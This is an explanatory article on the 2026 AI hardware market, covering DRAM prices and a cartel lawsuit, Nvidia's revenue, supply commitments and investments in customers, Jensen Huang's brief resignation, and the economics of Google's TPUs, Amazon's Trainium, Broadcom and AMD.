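CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times as high as a year earlier. Much of that growth must have come from higher prices. If CXMT's prices rose fourfold, as Micron's did, its output rose by about three quarters. CXMT is also catching up technically, and a leading phone brand was the first to use its LPDDR6, the newest generation of mobile memory. It also has an opportunity to sell HBM in China, because American export controls limit what its rivals can sell there.

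The big three's combined share of DRAM revenue has started to fall, from more than 91 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to a lawsuit against them, to 87 percent a year later. Most of the share they lost went to CXMT. But CXMT has only 9 percent of the market, too little to end a worldwide shortage, and its gross margin of almost 90 percent shows that it isn't selling at a deep discount.

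Goldman Sachs expects DRAM supply to fall short of demand by 5.1 percent in 2027 and 1.2 percent in 2028, TMTPost reports. The bank forecasts that contract prices will rise 32 percent in 2027 and fall 19 percent in 2028, which would leave them about 7 percent above their 2026 level (1.32 × 0.81 = 1.07). Memory would therefore stay expensive even after the 2028 fall. TrendForce also expects DRAM to stay scarce in 2027, with smaller price increases each quarter, and forecasts DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion that year.

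The two firms disagree about flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Goldman expects flash prices to rise 20 percent in 2027, while TrendForce expects oversupply and falling prices.

Manufacturers predict a longer shortage. Micron expects it to continue beyond 2027, Samsung through 2028, and SK Hynix possibly until 2030. They know their order books better than any analyst, but they are also trying to sign customers to five-year contracts, which customers won't sign if they expect prices to fall soon.

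### Scarce capacity or restraint by the sellers

Prices could be this high because demand exceeds what the factories can produce, or because a few sellers are holding back output, with or without an agreement.

A large seller can profit by selling less when buyers have no substitute. Suppose that a 10 percent rise in the price of DRAM reduces purchases by only 1 percent in the short run. If Samsung, with 38 percent of the market, withheld 5 percent of its output, total supply would fall by 1.9 percent and the price would rise by about 19 percent. Samsung's revenue would rise by 13 percent, without any other company's cooperation. Over several years the strategy becomes riskier because customers find ways to use less memory and rivals build factories.

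Some of the evidence is consistent with restraint. By May 2026, Micron's gross margin on memory for phones and PCs was 87 percent, compared with 83 percent in its cloud unit. The profit motive for moving factory lines to HBM had therefore weakened or even reversed, although HBM contracts would have kept Micron from moving many lines back. Micron also plans to return all of its excess cash to shareholders once restrictions tied to its American factory subsidies expire on December 9, 2026. Bank of America expects it to buy back $31.7 billion of its shares in fiscal 2027.

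Micron is spending heavily on new capacity, with planned capital spending of $27 billion in fiscal 2026 and $45 billion in fiscal 2027. Spending more wouldn't increase the memory supply quickly, because factories take years to build and ASML can't make enough lithography machines. Micron's first new factory in Idaho will process its first wafers in mid-2027, and the second should open in late 2028. DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 3Q 2026* (2026) finds that Samsung and SK Hynix are also expanding their DRAM factories and HBM packaging.

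Output is already rising. SK Hynix expects to ship around 25 percent more DRAM, measured in bits, in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, and Samsung expects an increase in the mid-to-high teens. Micron also doesn't seem to be hoarding chips, since its inventory was worth $8.6 billion at cost in May, only slightly more than the $8.4 billion nine months earlier.

Flash memory is a useful comparison because it has more large makers than DRAM. In the third quarter, Samsung had 28 percent of flash revenue, SK Hynix 19 percent, Japan's Kioxia 15 percent and China's YMTC 13 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026). The price per bit still rose by about 16 percent in a single quarter, so memory prices can rise quickly even in a market less concentrated than DRAM's. The comparison is imperfect because the three big DRAM makers also sell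 more than half of all flash.

Scarcity probably explains most of the increase in memory prices since mid-2025. Restraint in investment may well explain why the makers had so little spare capacity to begin with, but the losses of 2023 gave each company a good reason to be cautious on its own. The high profits of CXMT and the small Taiwanese makers don't show whether the cause is a shortage or a cartel, because these companies would benefit from high prices either way.

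### The old cartel and the new lawsuit

DRAM makers have fixed prices before. Between 1998 and 2002, salespeople from competing companies exchanged price information and coordinated prices for large computer makers such as Dell and Compaq. In the United States, Samsung pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $300 million. Hynix paid $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million, and several executives went to prison. Micron cooperated with prosecutors in return for leniency and paid no criminal fine, although TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) says it pleaded guilty as well. The European Commission fined nine makers a total of €331 million in 2010, and Micron again paid no fine.

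In a later case, buyers accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018, but a federal court in California dismissed the suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. *Making History*, a publication by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny, lists the case among the firm's successes.

Seventeen consumers and small businesses filed a new suit against the three companies in June 2026. The plaintiffs say DRAM prices rose 697 percent in 18 months while none of the companies meaningfully expanded its capacity for ordinary memory. Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that the companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the earlier one. On November 14, Judge Noël Wise disagreed and refused to dismiss the new suit.

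American law doesn't forbid competitors from making similar decisions independently, even if prices rise as a result. The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement, so they need additional facts that suggest one. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) explains which allegations Wise accepted as sufficient at this stage:

- All three companies decided to stop making DDR4 within the same quarter, while customers still used it widely.
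- They locked up HBM supply in long-term contracts, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of ordinary DRAM.
- Micron closed Crucial, and Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM factories, despite record prices.
- In January 2026 all three began asking customers nearly identical questions about how they would use the memory they ordered.

Wise agreed with the companies that their move to HBM proved nothing by itself, because HBM was more profitable at the time. She also gave no weight to their meetings at trade conferences and treated the market's concentration as neutral.

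The most interesting allegation is that three rivals adopted almost the same questions for customers in the same month. A seller has good reason to vet orders during a shortage, as TSMC does, but the similarity and timing of the questions are harder to explain. Wise wrote that the questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy". The failure to build factories is weaker evidence, because a large maker can profit from limiting its capacity without an agreement, and the makers had just been through a severe slump.

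Wise had to assume the allegations were true, so her decision doesn't mean the companies conspired. They must file their answers by December 7, and the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and documents, which may show whether the three companies discussed output or customer vetting.

On July 15, 2026, Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price-fixing of the small chips that connect processors to memory (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). None of those companies is a large DRAM maker.

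## Nvidia: how a company without factories took most accelerator revenue

High memory prices have hardly reduced Nvidia's profits so far. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, and its gross margin was 74.8 percent, slightly higher than a year earlier. Its data center business brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 percent of revenue. Operating expenses, mostly research, were only $9.2 billion, which left $77.5 billion in operating income.

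Nvidia's costs are starting to rise faster than its revenue. For the quarter that ends in January 2027, it forecasts revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent, according to a summary of its filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The revenue forecast overstates growth because that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Thirteen weeks at the same rate would bring in about $121 billion, only 4 percent more than the October quarter. But Nvidia's forecasts tend to be cautious. It had predicted $108 billion for the October quarter, Fortune (2026) reported, and beat that by 7 percent.

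Three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Nvidia doesn't name them, and direct customers are often server makers, so these figures don't show who ends up with the chips.

Nvidia's breakdown of data center sales is more useful for that. Hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centers, accounted for $60.1 billion in the October quarter. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The growth rates in the filing imply that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70 percent.

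### From graphics cards to AI

Jensen Huang and two other engineers founded Nvidia in 1993 to design graphics chips for video games. Drawing a picture means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels, so these chips did many calculations at once. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations.

Such chips suit neural networks very well, because running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used CUDA and two gaming cards to train AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Other researchers copied the method, and Nvidia added circuits and software for neural networks years before most of its competitors.

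Nvidia then grew faster than a company with its own factories could have. Its data center revenue in the October quarter was about seven times what it earned in the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2023. A leading-edge factory takes years to build, so an integrated manufacturer would have had to predict this demand well before ChatGPT came out. Nvidia could order from TSMC, which had already built leading-edge capacity, mainly for phone and PC processors.

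### CUDA and the cost of switching

Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a free programming framework that runs each operation on the chip with a small ready-made program called a kernel. PyTorch also works with AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs, so a standard model can often move to them with few changes. Moving is harder for a company that has written its own kernels to speed up its models, because it has to rewrite and tune them. Its engineers also have to learn new tools for diagnosing why a job on thousands of chips has stopped.

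In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis published tests that measured how much software mattered. AMD's MI300X accelerator was rated at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 32 percent more than the 989 trillion of Nvidia's H100. But when SemiAnalysis ran large matrix multiplications, the MI300X reached only about 620 trillion, 14 percent less than the H100's roughly 720 trillion. SemiAnalysis also ran into many bugs in AMD's software and needed help from AMD's engineers to fix them. AMD has put a lot of work into its software since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

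Language models are making it easier to rewrite code for other chips. Heakl and colleagues (2025), in *CASS*, trained models to translate CUDA programs into AMD's equivalent language. The best model translated 95 percent of the test programs correctly, and in more than 85 percent of cases the result performed about as well as code written for AMD's chips. It got only 37.5 percent right when translating low-level machine instructions. The study tested individual programs, which are much easier to move than a whole training system, but today's coding models are much better than the ones it used.

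Whether a company saves money by switching from Nvidia depends mainly on how many chips it buys. Suppose rival chips do the same work for 30 percent less. A cloud company that spends $10 billion a year on accelerators would save $3 billion a year. If moving its software cost $200 million, it would recover that in less than a month. A smaller company that spends $20 million a year would save $6 million a year. If its move cost $10 million, it would need 20 months to break even, and by then Nvidia would have a new generation on sale.

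CUDA therefore does much to keep small and medium-sized buyers with Nvidia but little to keep hyperscalers, which account for more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue and can afford to design their own chips. Nvidia is also trying to strengthen its ties with ordinary developers, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models.

### Networking and complete racks

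Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results after every step. If a step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of waiting for data from other chips, doubling the chips' speed cuts it from 100 milliseconds to 60. The chips then spend a third of their time waiting, up from a fifth. Cutting the step to 50 milliseconds requires doubling the network's speed too.

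Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia's networking business had revenue of $8.2 billion. Nvidia's own connection between chips, NVLink, lets the 72 GPUs in a rack work almost like one large processor. A competitor with a good chip now has to offer a good rack and network as well, or find partners that can.

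This advantage is easier to copy than CUDA. Broadcom sells very fast Ethernet switches to anyone, and large cloud companies have plenty of experience designing networks and racks. Selling complete racks also created more ways for Nvidia's products to fail. In January 2025 The Information reported that early Blackwell racks had overheated and that several large customers had cut or delayed their orders.

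### A new generation every year

Nvidia used to introduce a new data center architecture about every two years, but it now aims to release a new or improved product every year. Its newest, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was almost a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter.

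Nvidia can afford this pace because it spreads the cost of research over so many sales. Its $9.2 billion in quarterly operating expenses is 8 percent of its revenue, but would be almost 70 percent of AMD's. A rival that needs two years to design a chip also has to beat the product Nvidia will be selling when that chip comes out.

The schedule leaves little time to fix mistakes. In 2024 Nvidia had to change one of the photomasks for Blackwell because too few chips worked, which delayed large shipments by a few months. The delay did Nvidia little harm because no competitor had enough chips to take the orders. Faster releases also reduce the value of the chips customers already own, so buyers that borrowed against them may be more reluctant to buy the next generation.

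### Buying supply in advance

Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October. Memory is probably the largest item. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a July figure of $160 billion for memory, which would be 57 percent of the total at the time.

The October quarter's revenue and margin imply production costs of about $29 billion, so the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of supply at that rate. But Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75 percent in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). That would bring revenue to around $740 billion and production costs to about $210 billion, so the commitments would last a little under two years.

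Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this buying keeps rivals from getting enough capacity at TSMC and other suppliers. This effect is plausible, since Nvidia was expected to take about 60 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging in 2026. But Nvidia would need most of this supply even if it had no wish to hurt rivals. In August Huang said demand would support faster growth than the 70 percent Nvidia was then forecasting, and that supply was the limit. Firm orders also give suppliers a reason to build factories, which eventually helps every chip designer.

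This is probably Nvidia's strongest advantage while parts are scarce, but it is also the one most likely to hurt the company. Fabless companies normally avoid the risk of paying for idle factories. Nvidia has taken on much of that risk through its contracts, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable.

### Investments in customers

Nvidia also spends money on the companies that use its chips. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion after the supply commitments. Some of that is probably rent for computing capacity, which Nvidia leases from cloud companies that bought its chips. In October 2025 it had already promised them $26 billion.

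The table lists some of its largest known investments in AI developers and cloud companies, with the most recent terms the companies have announced.

| Company | Nvidia's investment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 billion | Shares, announced in February 2026; OpenAI will use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity |
| Anthropic | up to $10 billion | Announced in November 2025; Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity that runs on Nvidia chips |
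| CoreWeave | $2 billion | Shares at $87.20 each, January 2026; Nvidia must also buy cloud capacity CoreWeave can't sell until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion |
| Nebius | $2 billion | Announced in March 2026; Nebius plans to install more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030 |

The OpenAI deal is much smaller than the one the companies first announced. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. They never turned it into a binding contract, and in March 2026 Huang said an investment of that size was probably "not in the cards".

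### Following the money through the OpenAI deal

Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion for about 3.5 percent of its shares. OpenAI usually rents accelerators from cloud companies instead of buying them. The cloud companies pay for the data centers with their own cash and loans. They buy servers from manufacturers, which buy the chips from Nvidia.

Huang estimated in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At $35 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $175 billion in sales. With a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would pay about $44 billion to TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers, and keep $131 billion before research and other expenses.

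OpenAI then has to pay rent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt a year. At the same rate, 5 gigawatts would cost $67 billion a year, so Nvidia's $30 billion would cover a little over five months. The rest has to come from OpenAI's paying users and other investors.

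Nvidia's contribution still affects its accounts. If it had instead given OpenAI's suppliers a $30 billion discount, its sales from the project would be $145 billion and its gross margin about 70 percent. By investing, it reports the full $175 billion in sales and a higher margin, and it owns shares that could become very valuable or worthless.

### Is this circular finance?

Critics say Nvidia is paying for some of its own sales, so its revenue overstates demand. They often compare it with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent billions of dollars to its customers in the late 1990s. When many of those customers went bankrupt, Lucent lost the loans and the future orders.

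Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said it did not rely on vendor financing and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money elsewhere. Supporters add that the deals speed up construction. A young cloud company has to pay for land, electricity and equipment long before it has revenue, and banks lend more readily if Nvidia has promised to rent any unsold capacity.

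Nvidia's investments are too small to explain most of its revenue. Even the $30 billion for OpenAI is about 7 percent of Nvidia's expected revenue this fiscal year, and highly profitable hyperscalers buy more than half of its data center products. But those hyperscalers buy some of their chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nvidia's sales depend more on a few AI developers than its customer list suggests. The critics are right that revenue from these developers is riskier than revenue from companies that pay out of their profits. A guarantee speeds up construction only when lenders would otherwise consider the project too risky, so the faster construction comes with that risk.

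### What a fall in demand would do

If demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it no longer needed. At production costs of 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue, $390 billion of supplies would support almost $1.4 trillion in sales. If sales were 30 percent lower than that, Nvidia would have about $117 billion of supplies left over, though it might cancel some orders or resell some memory. That $117 billion equals about one and a half quarters of its current operating income, which would also be falling. Nvidia's shares in its customers would lose value too, and it would have to rent capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell.

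Nvidia went through a small version of this in 2022, when demand for gaming cards collapsed. It took a $1.3 billion charge, mostly for excess inventory, and its quarterly gross margin fell to 43.5 percent.

Smaller cloud companies would be in much more danger, because they have large debts and few other businesses. They would still owe interest if customers stopped renting or demanded lower prices. Some lenders have accepted accelerators as collateral, and if several borrowers defaulted together, those lenders would have to sell used chips when demand was weak. The used chips would also compete with Nvidia's new products.

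OpenAI and other AI developers would owe payments on long rental contracts and have a harder time raising money. Those that survived could rent computing power cheaply. Hyperscalers would write down the value of some of their equipment, but most could cover the loss with income from their other businesses.

Contracts and, in some cases, cash deposits would protect TSMC and the memory makers at first. But a supplier gains little by forcing its largest customer to take chips it can't sell, so they would probably renegotiate and share the loss. They would also be left with the factories they are now building to meet Nvidia's forecasts.

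### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The announcement gave no reason. Four days earlier, the board had opened an investigation after news reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang through a personal relationship.

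Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value between the start of the investigation and Jensen Huang's resignation, and its shares then fell as much as another 10 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). On November 17 the company published its quarterly results on schedule. Kress told analysts that it was "business as usual" and raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70 to 75 percent. Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The shares rose more than 4 percent in late trading, Wheatley reports.

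Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. It had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kress went back to being only chief financial officer, Jones stayed on as chair, and the investigation continued. Nvidia's shares opened about 30 percent higher, according to *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* (Combs, 2026).

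Nvidia reported no interruption to its operations. Its Vera Rubin racks had already reached several cloud companies, and TSMC and the memory makers were working on orders that Nvidia had placed long before. The good quarterly results covered a period that ended 18 days before Huang resigned, so they don't show how well the company ran without him. The higher forecast is slightly better evidence, but it also rested mostly on existing orders and supply contracts. A missing chief executive is more likely to affect decisions about which chips to design and how much capacity to reserve, and those decisions take years to show results.

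The fall in Nvidia's share price shows that investors thought Huang mattered a great deal, although some of it may have reflected fears about espionage or government action against the company. The board's consultation with the government is better evidence of dependence on Nvidia, because few companies would need to reassure the public that their choice of chief executive is safe for national security. But the episode can't show what would happen if Nvidia stopped delivering chips, because it kept delivering them throughout.

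### One flaw in most of the world's accelerators

Nvidia's chips also share a lot of software, including the drivers that let an operating system use them and the tools that let several customers share a server. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied over 66 percent of the computing capacity shipped by late 2025, which is a rough upper limit on how much a single flaw in that software could affect. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different software, so the same flaw probably wouldn't affect them.

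In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed and fixed a serious flaw in its Container Toolkit. Cloud companies use containers to keep customers' programs apart on the same machine, and the toolkit gives those programs access to the GPU. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, had found that a malicious container could take control of the whole server, allowing an attacker to read or change other customers' data and AI models. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments contained the vulnerable software.

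Relying on one supplier has advantages when a security flaw affects its software. Many researchers look for flaws in software this widely used, and Nvidia can write one fix for everyone. But each data center operator has to install the fix, and operators often postpone updates that would interrupt a long training job. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs, which makes servers that haven't installed it easier targets.

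## Google, Amazon and Broadcom: large buyers that design their own chips

A few companies buy so many accelerators that designing their own can save them money. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. Google alone had about 25 percent, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of those, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while the other four hyperscalers had bought most of their capacity from Nvidia.

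If the other four hyperscalers were equal in size, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the concentration index for chip ownership (25² + 4 × 11.5²), and smaller owners would add little. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than accelerator design. But owners don't use all of their chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity from cloud companies.

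### How many chips it takes to pay for a design

A chip design is a fixed cost, so the number of chips a company needs to break even is:

break-even number = design cost / saving per chip

Suppose a hyperscaler spends $1 billion to develop its own accelerator and the software for it, then pays $18,000 for each chip, including memory. Both figures are illustrative. Nvidia's B200 costs about $32,000. The saving depends heavily on the new chip's speed, because the hyperscaler would need more of a slower chip to do the same work.

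| Speed of the custom chip | Same as a B200 | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chips per B200 replaced | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Cost of those chips | $18,000 | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Saving per B200 replaced | $14,000 | $8,000 | −$4,000 |
| B200s replaced to recover $1 billion | 71,000 | 125,000 | never |

In the best case the company has to replace 71,000 B200s, which would have cost it $2.3 billion. A company that spends less than that on accelerators before the design goes out of date is better off buying from Nvidia. Google spends far more. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. The average TPU in that quarter was rated at 2.5 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a B200, so the first column applies. At that rate of shipment, Google would recover $1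 billion in a little over a week.

Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators and buy huge numbers of chips, but they make far fewer of their own than Google or Amazon do, according to Epoch AI. The last column helps explain why. Google has had more practice, having started work on TPUs in 2013 after concluding that it would otherwise have to double its number of data centers to use AI widely.

The table also leaves out electricity, networking and buildings. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, included them and estimated that Google's total cost per chip for its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, was about 44 percent lower than for a chip in an Nvidia GB200 server. Ironwood's rated speed and memory bandwidth were about 10 percent lower, so Google's cost per unit of rated speed was about 38 percent lower (0.56 / 0.9 = 0.62). Outside customers also pay Google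 a profit margin, so their savings relative to the GB200 were smaller, at up to 30 percent per chip, or about 22 percent per unit of rated speed.

Whether customers get those savings depends on their engineers. Patel and colleagues think a skilled team can run TPUs closer to their rated speed than Nvidia's chips, partly because Nvidia advertises speeds that its chips can't sustain. Anthropic, for example, has former Google engineers who know the hardware well. But Google doesn't share its best TPU software tools, so a less experienced customer could easily do worse. The estimates are also a year old, and Nvidia has since started selling Vera Rubin.

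A customer may save money just by threatening to switch. Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had already saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips without installing any TPUs, because Nvidia preferred investing in its customers to cutting prices. That figure matches the $100 billion investment Nvidia was then planning, divided by the roughly $350 billion in sales that would have come with it. The same calculation gives 17 percent for the smaller deal the companies eventually made. Even 17 percent overstates the discount unless the OpenAI shares Nvidia received turn out to be worthless.

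### Who makes a TPU, and who gets the money

Google designs the TPU's architecture, including how arithmetic units and memory are arranged on the chip and how chips connect to each other. It also writes the software. Broadcom turns the architecture into a physical layout, adds its own circuits (such as those that send data between chips), and manages production. TSMC makes the dies and packages them with high-bandwidth memory from the same three makers that supply Nvidia.

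Epoch AI estimates that 63 percent of what the four largest designers spend on components goes to memory makers, 15 percent to packaging, and 13 to 14 percent to processor dies. TSMC, which supplies both the packaging and the dies, therefore gets less than half as much as the memory makers. A company that designs its own accelerator avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin but still pays the memory makers' margins.

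Google also has to pay Broadcom. In the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion, and 73 percent of that, or about $12.2 billion, came from custom accelerators, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Dividing the $12.2 billion by 800,000 TPUs gives about $15,000 each. The true average is probably somewhat lower, since Broadcom had also begun shipping a chip for OpenAI. Broadcom doesn't supply the memory, which cost around $2,900 for a chip like the B200 at Epoch AI's 2025 prices. Adding that makes $18,000 a reasonable guess at the full price. This estimate isn't independent evidence, though, because Epoch AI works out TPU shipments partly from Broadcom's finances.

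Broadcom earns much less than Nvidia per gigawatt of data center capacity. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years for data centers totaling about 30 gigawatts. That is about $12 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $35 billion that Jensen Huang said goes to Nvidia. Some of the difference is Nvidia's higher profit, but Nvidia's figure also covers memory and complete racks.

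Google has tried to avoid depending on Broadcom alone. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working on one version of the eighth-generation TPU, called v8t, while Broadcom makes another, the 8i. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company was already shipping the 8i even though MediaTek had started first. Tan wants customers to think Broadcom is hard to replace, but MediaTek's delay suggests that it is.

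Tan also said that the 8i matches or beats Vera Rubin and that OpenAI's chip, Jalapeno, runs the company's models at half the cost of a GPU. As a seller, he has a commercial interest in both comparisons. OpenAI and Broadcom designed Jalapeno for OpenAI's own models, which gives it an advantage that a general-purpose chip can't have. It might do less well on other companies' models, or on OpenAI's if their design changes a lot.

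### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's chip design group, Annapurna Labs, is responsible for its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI notes that Marvell and the Taiwanese company Alchip do some of the work for Amazon that Broadcom does for Google. TSMC makes the chips. Amazon said this spring that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months and that over half of them were Trainium. It also planned to install more than a million Nvidia GPUs, so it remains a very large Nvidia customer even though it designs its own chips.

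Amazon's chip business passed $25 billion in annualized revenue this summer. That figure includes Graviton, its ordinary server processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and storage in its servers, so it can't be compared directly with Nvidia's accelerator sales.

Trainium used to be attractive mainly for its price, but it now seems competitive on performance as well. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in SemiAnalysis's benchmark for running AI models. The benchmark doesn't cover training, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin is a tougher competitor than the GB300. Still, Amazon's customers now have a second chip to consider, and OpenAI has committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027.

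### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

Sales of custom chips are growing faster than Nvidia's sales, from a much smaller base. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221 percent in a year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, while Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled. Over that year, Broadcom's AI revenue rose from the equivalent of about 9 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to about 14 percent. Broadcom expects AI revenue of $58 billion in the fiscal year now ending, $115 billion in the next and $230 billion in the year after. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet the forecasts for the next two years and could ship more, but he wasn't sure that customers would have their data centers ready in time.

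Nvidia had hardly any competition in 2022 and 2023 among chips that anyone could buy. TechInsights put its share of data center GPU shipments, which exclude Google's TPUs, at 98 percent in 2023 and about the same in 2022. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for a little over 66 percent of all the computing capacity that the five largest designers had shipped, and TPUs accounted for about a fifth. There is no consistent series for Nvidia's share of capacity since 2022, because Epoch AI only tracks TPUs properly from 2023.

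Nvidia's share of new capacity is probably lower now. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Steady growth would imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. The 2 million that Broadcom shipped as TPUs would be a quarter of that 8 million. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei kept their combined share of about 14 percent, Nvidia would have around 60 percent. This estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points, but it suggests that Nvidia's share is slowly declining from a very strong position.

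Nvidia has lost share while selling far more. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped about 221,000 A100s and H100s in the third quarter of 2022, with a total capacity of 74,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped 27 times that capacity in TPUs alone in one quarter this year.

### AMD sells to everyone

AMD is Nvidia's main rival in selling accelerators to companies that can't design their own, and it also sells to companies that can. It began shipping its newest accelerator, the MI455X, in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have installed the first racks. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. For comparison, Broadcom expects to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs to Anthropic alone that year.

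AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, about half of Broadcom's AI revenue, and much of AMD's figure came from ordinary server processors. In August, Morgan (2026) judged in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share in AI systems. The MI455X had not yet shipped in volume, so next year's sales will be a better test.

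AMD has also paid for customers, using its own shares. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of accelerators and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI gets the shares in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. Nvidia instead pays cash for shares in its customer. Both arrangements lower what OpenAI effectively pays without lowering the list price for anyone else.

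### Selling TPUs to other companies, and paying for them

Google has rented TPUs through its cloud since 2018, but until recently it used most of them itself. That changed in October 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 from Broadcom, in finished racks, for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion. That is $25,000 per chip to buy and $70,000 to rent. The rent also covers electricity, buildings and maintenance for the length of the contract, as well as Google's profit.

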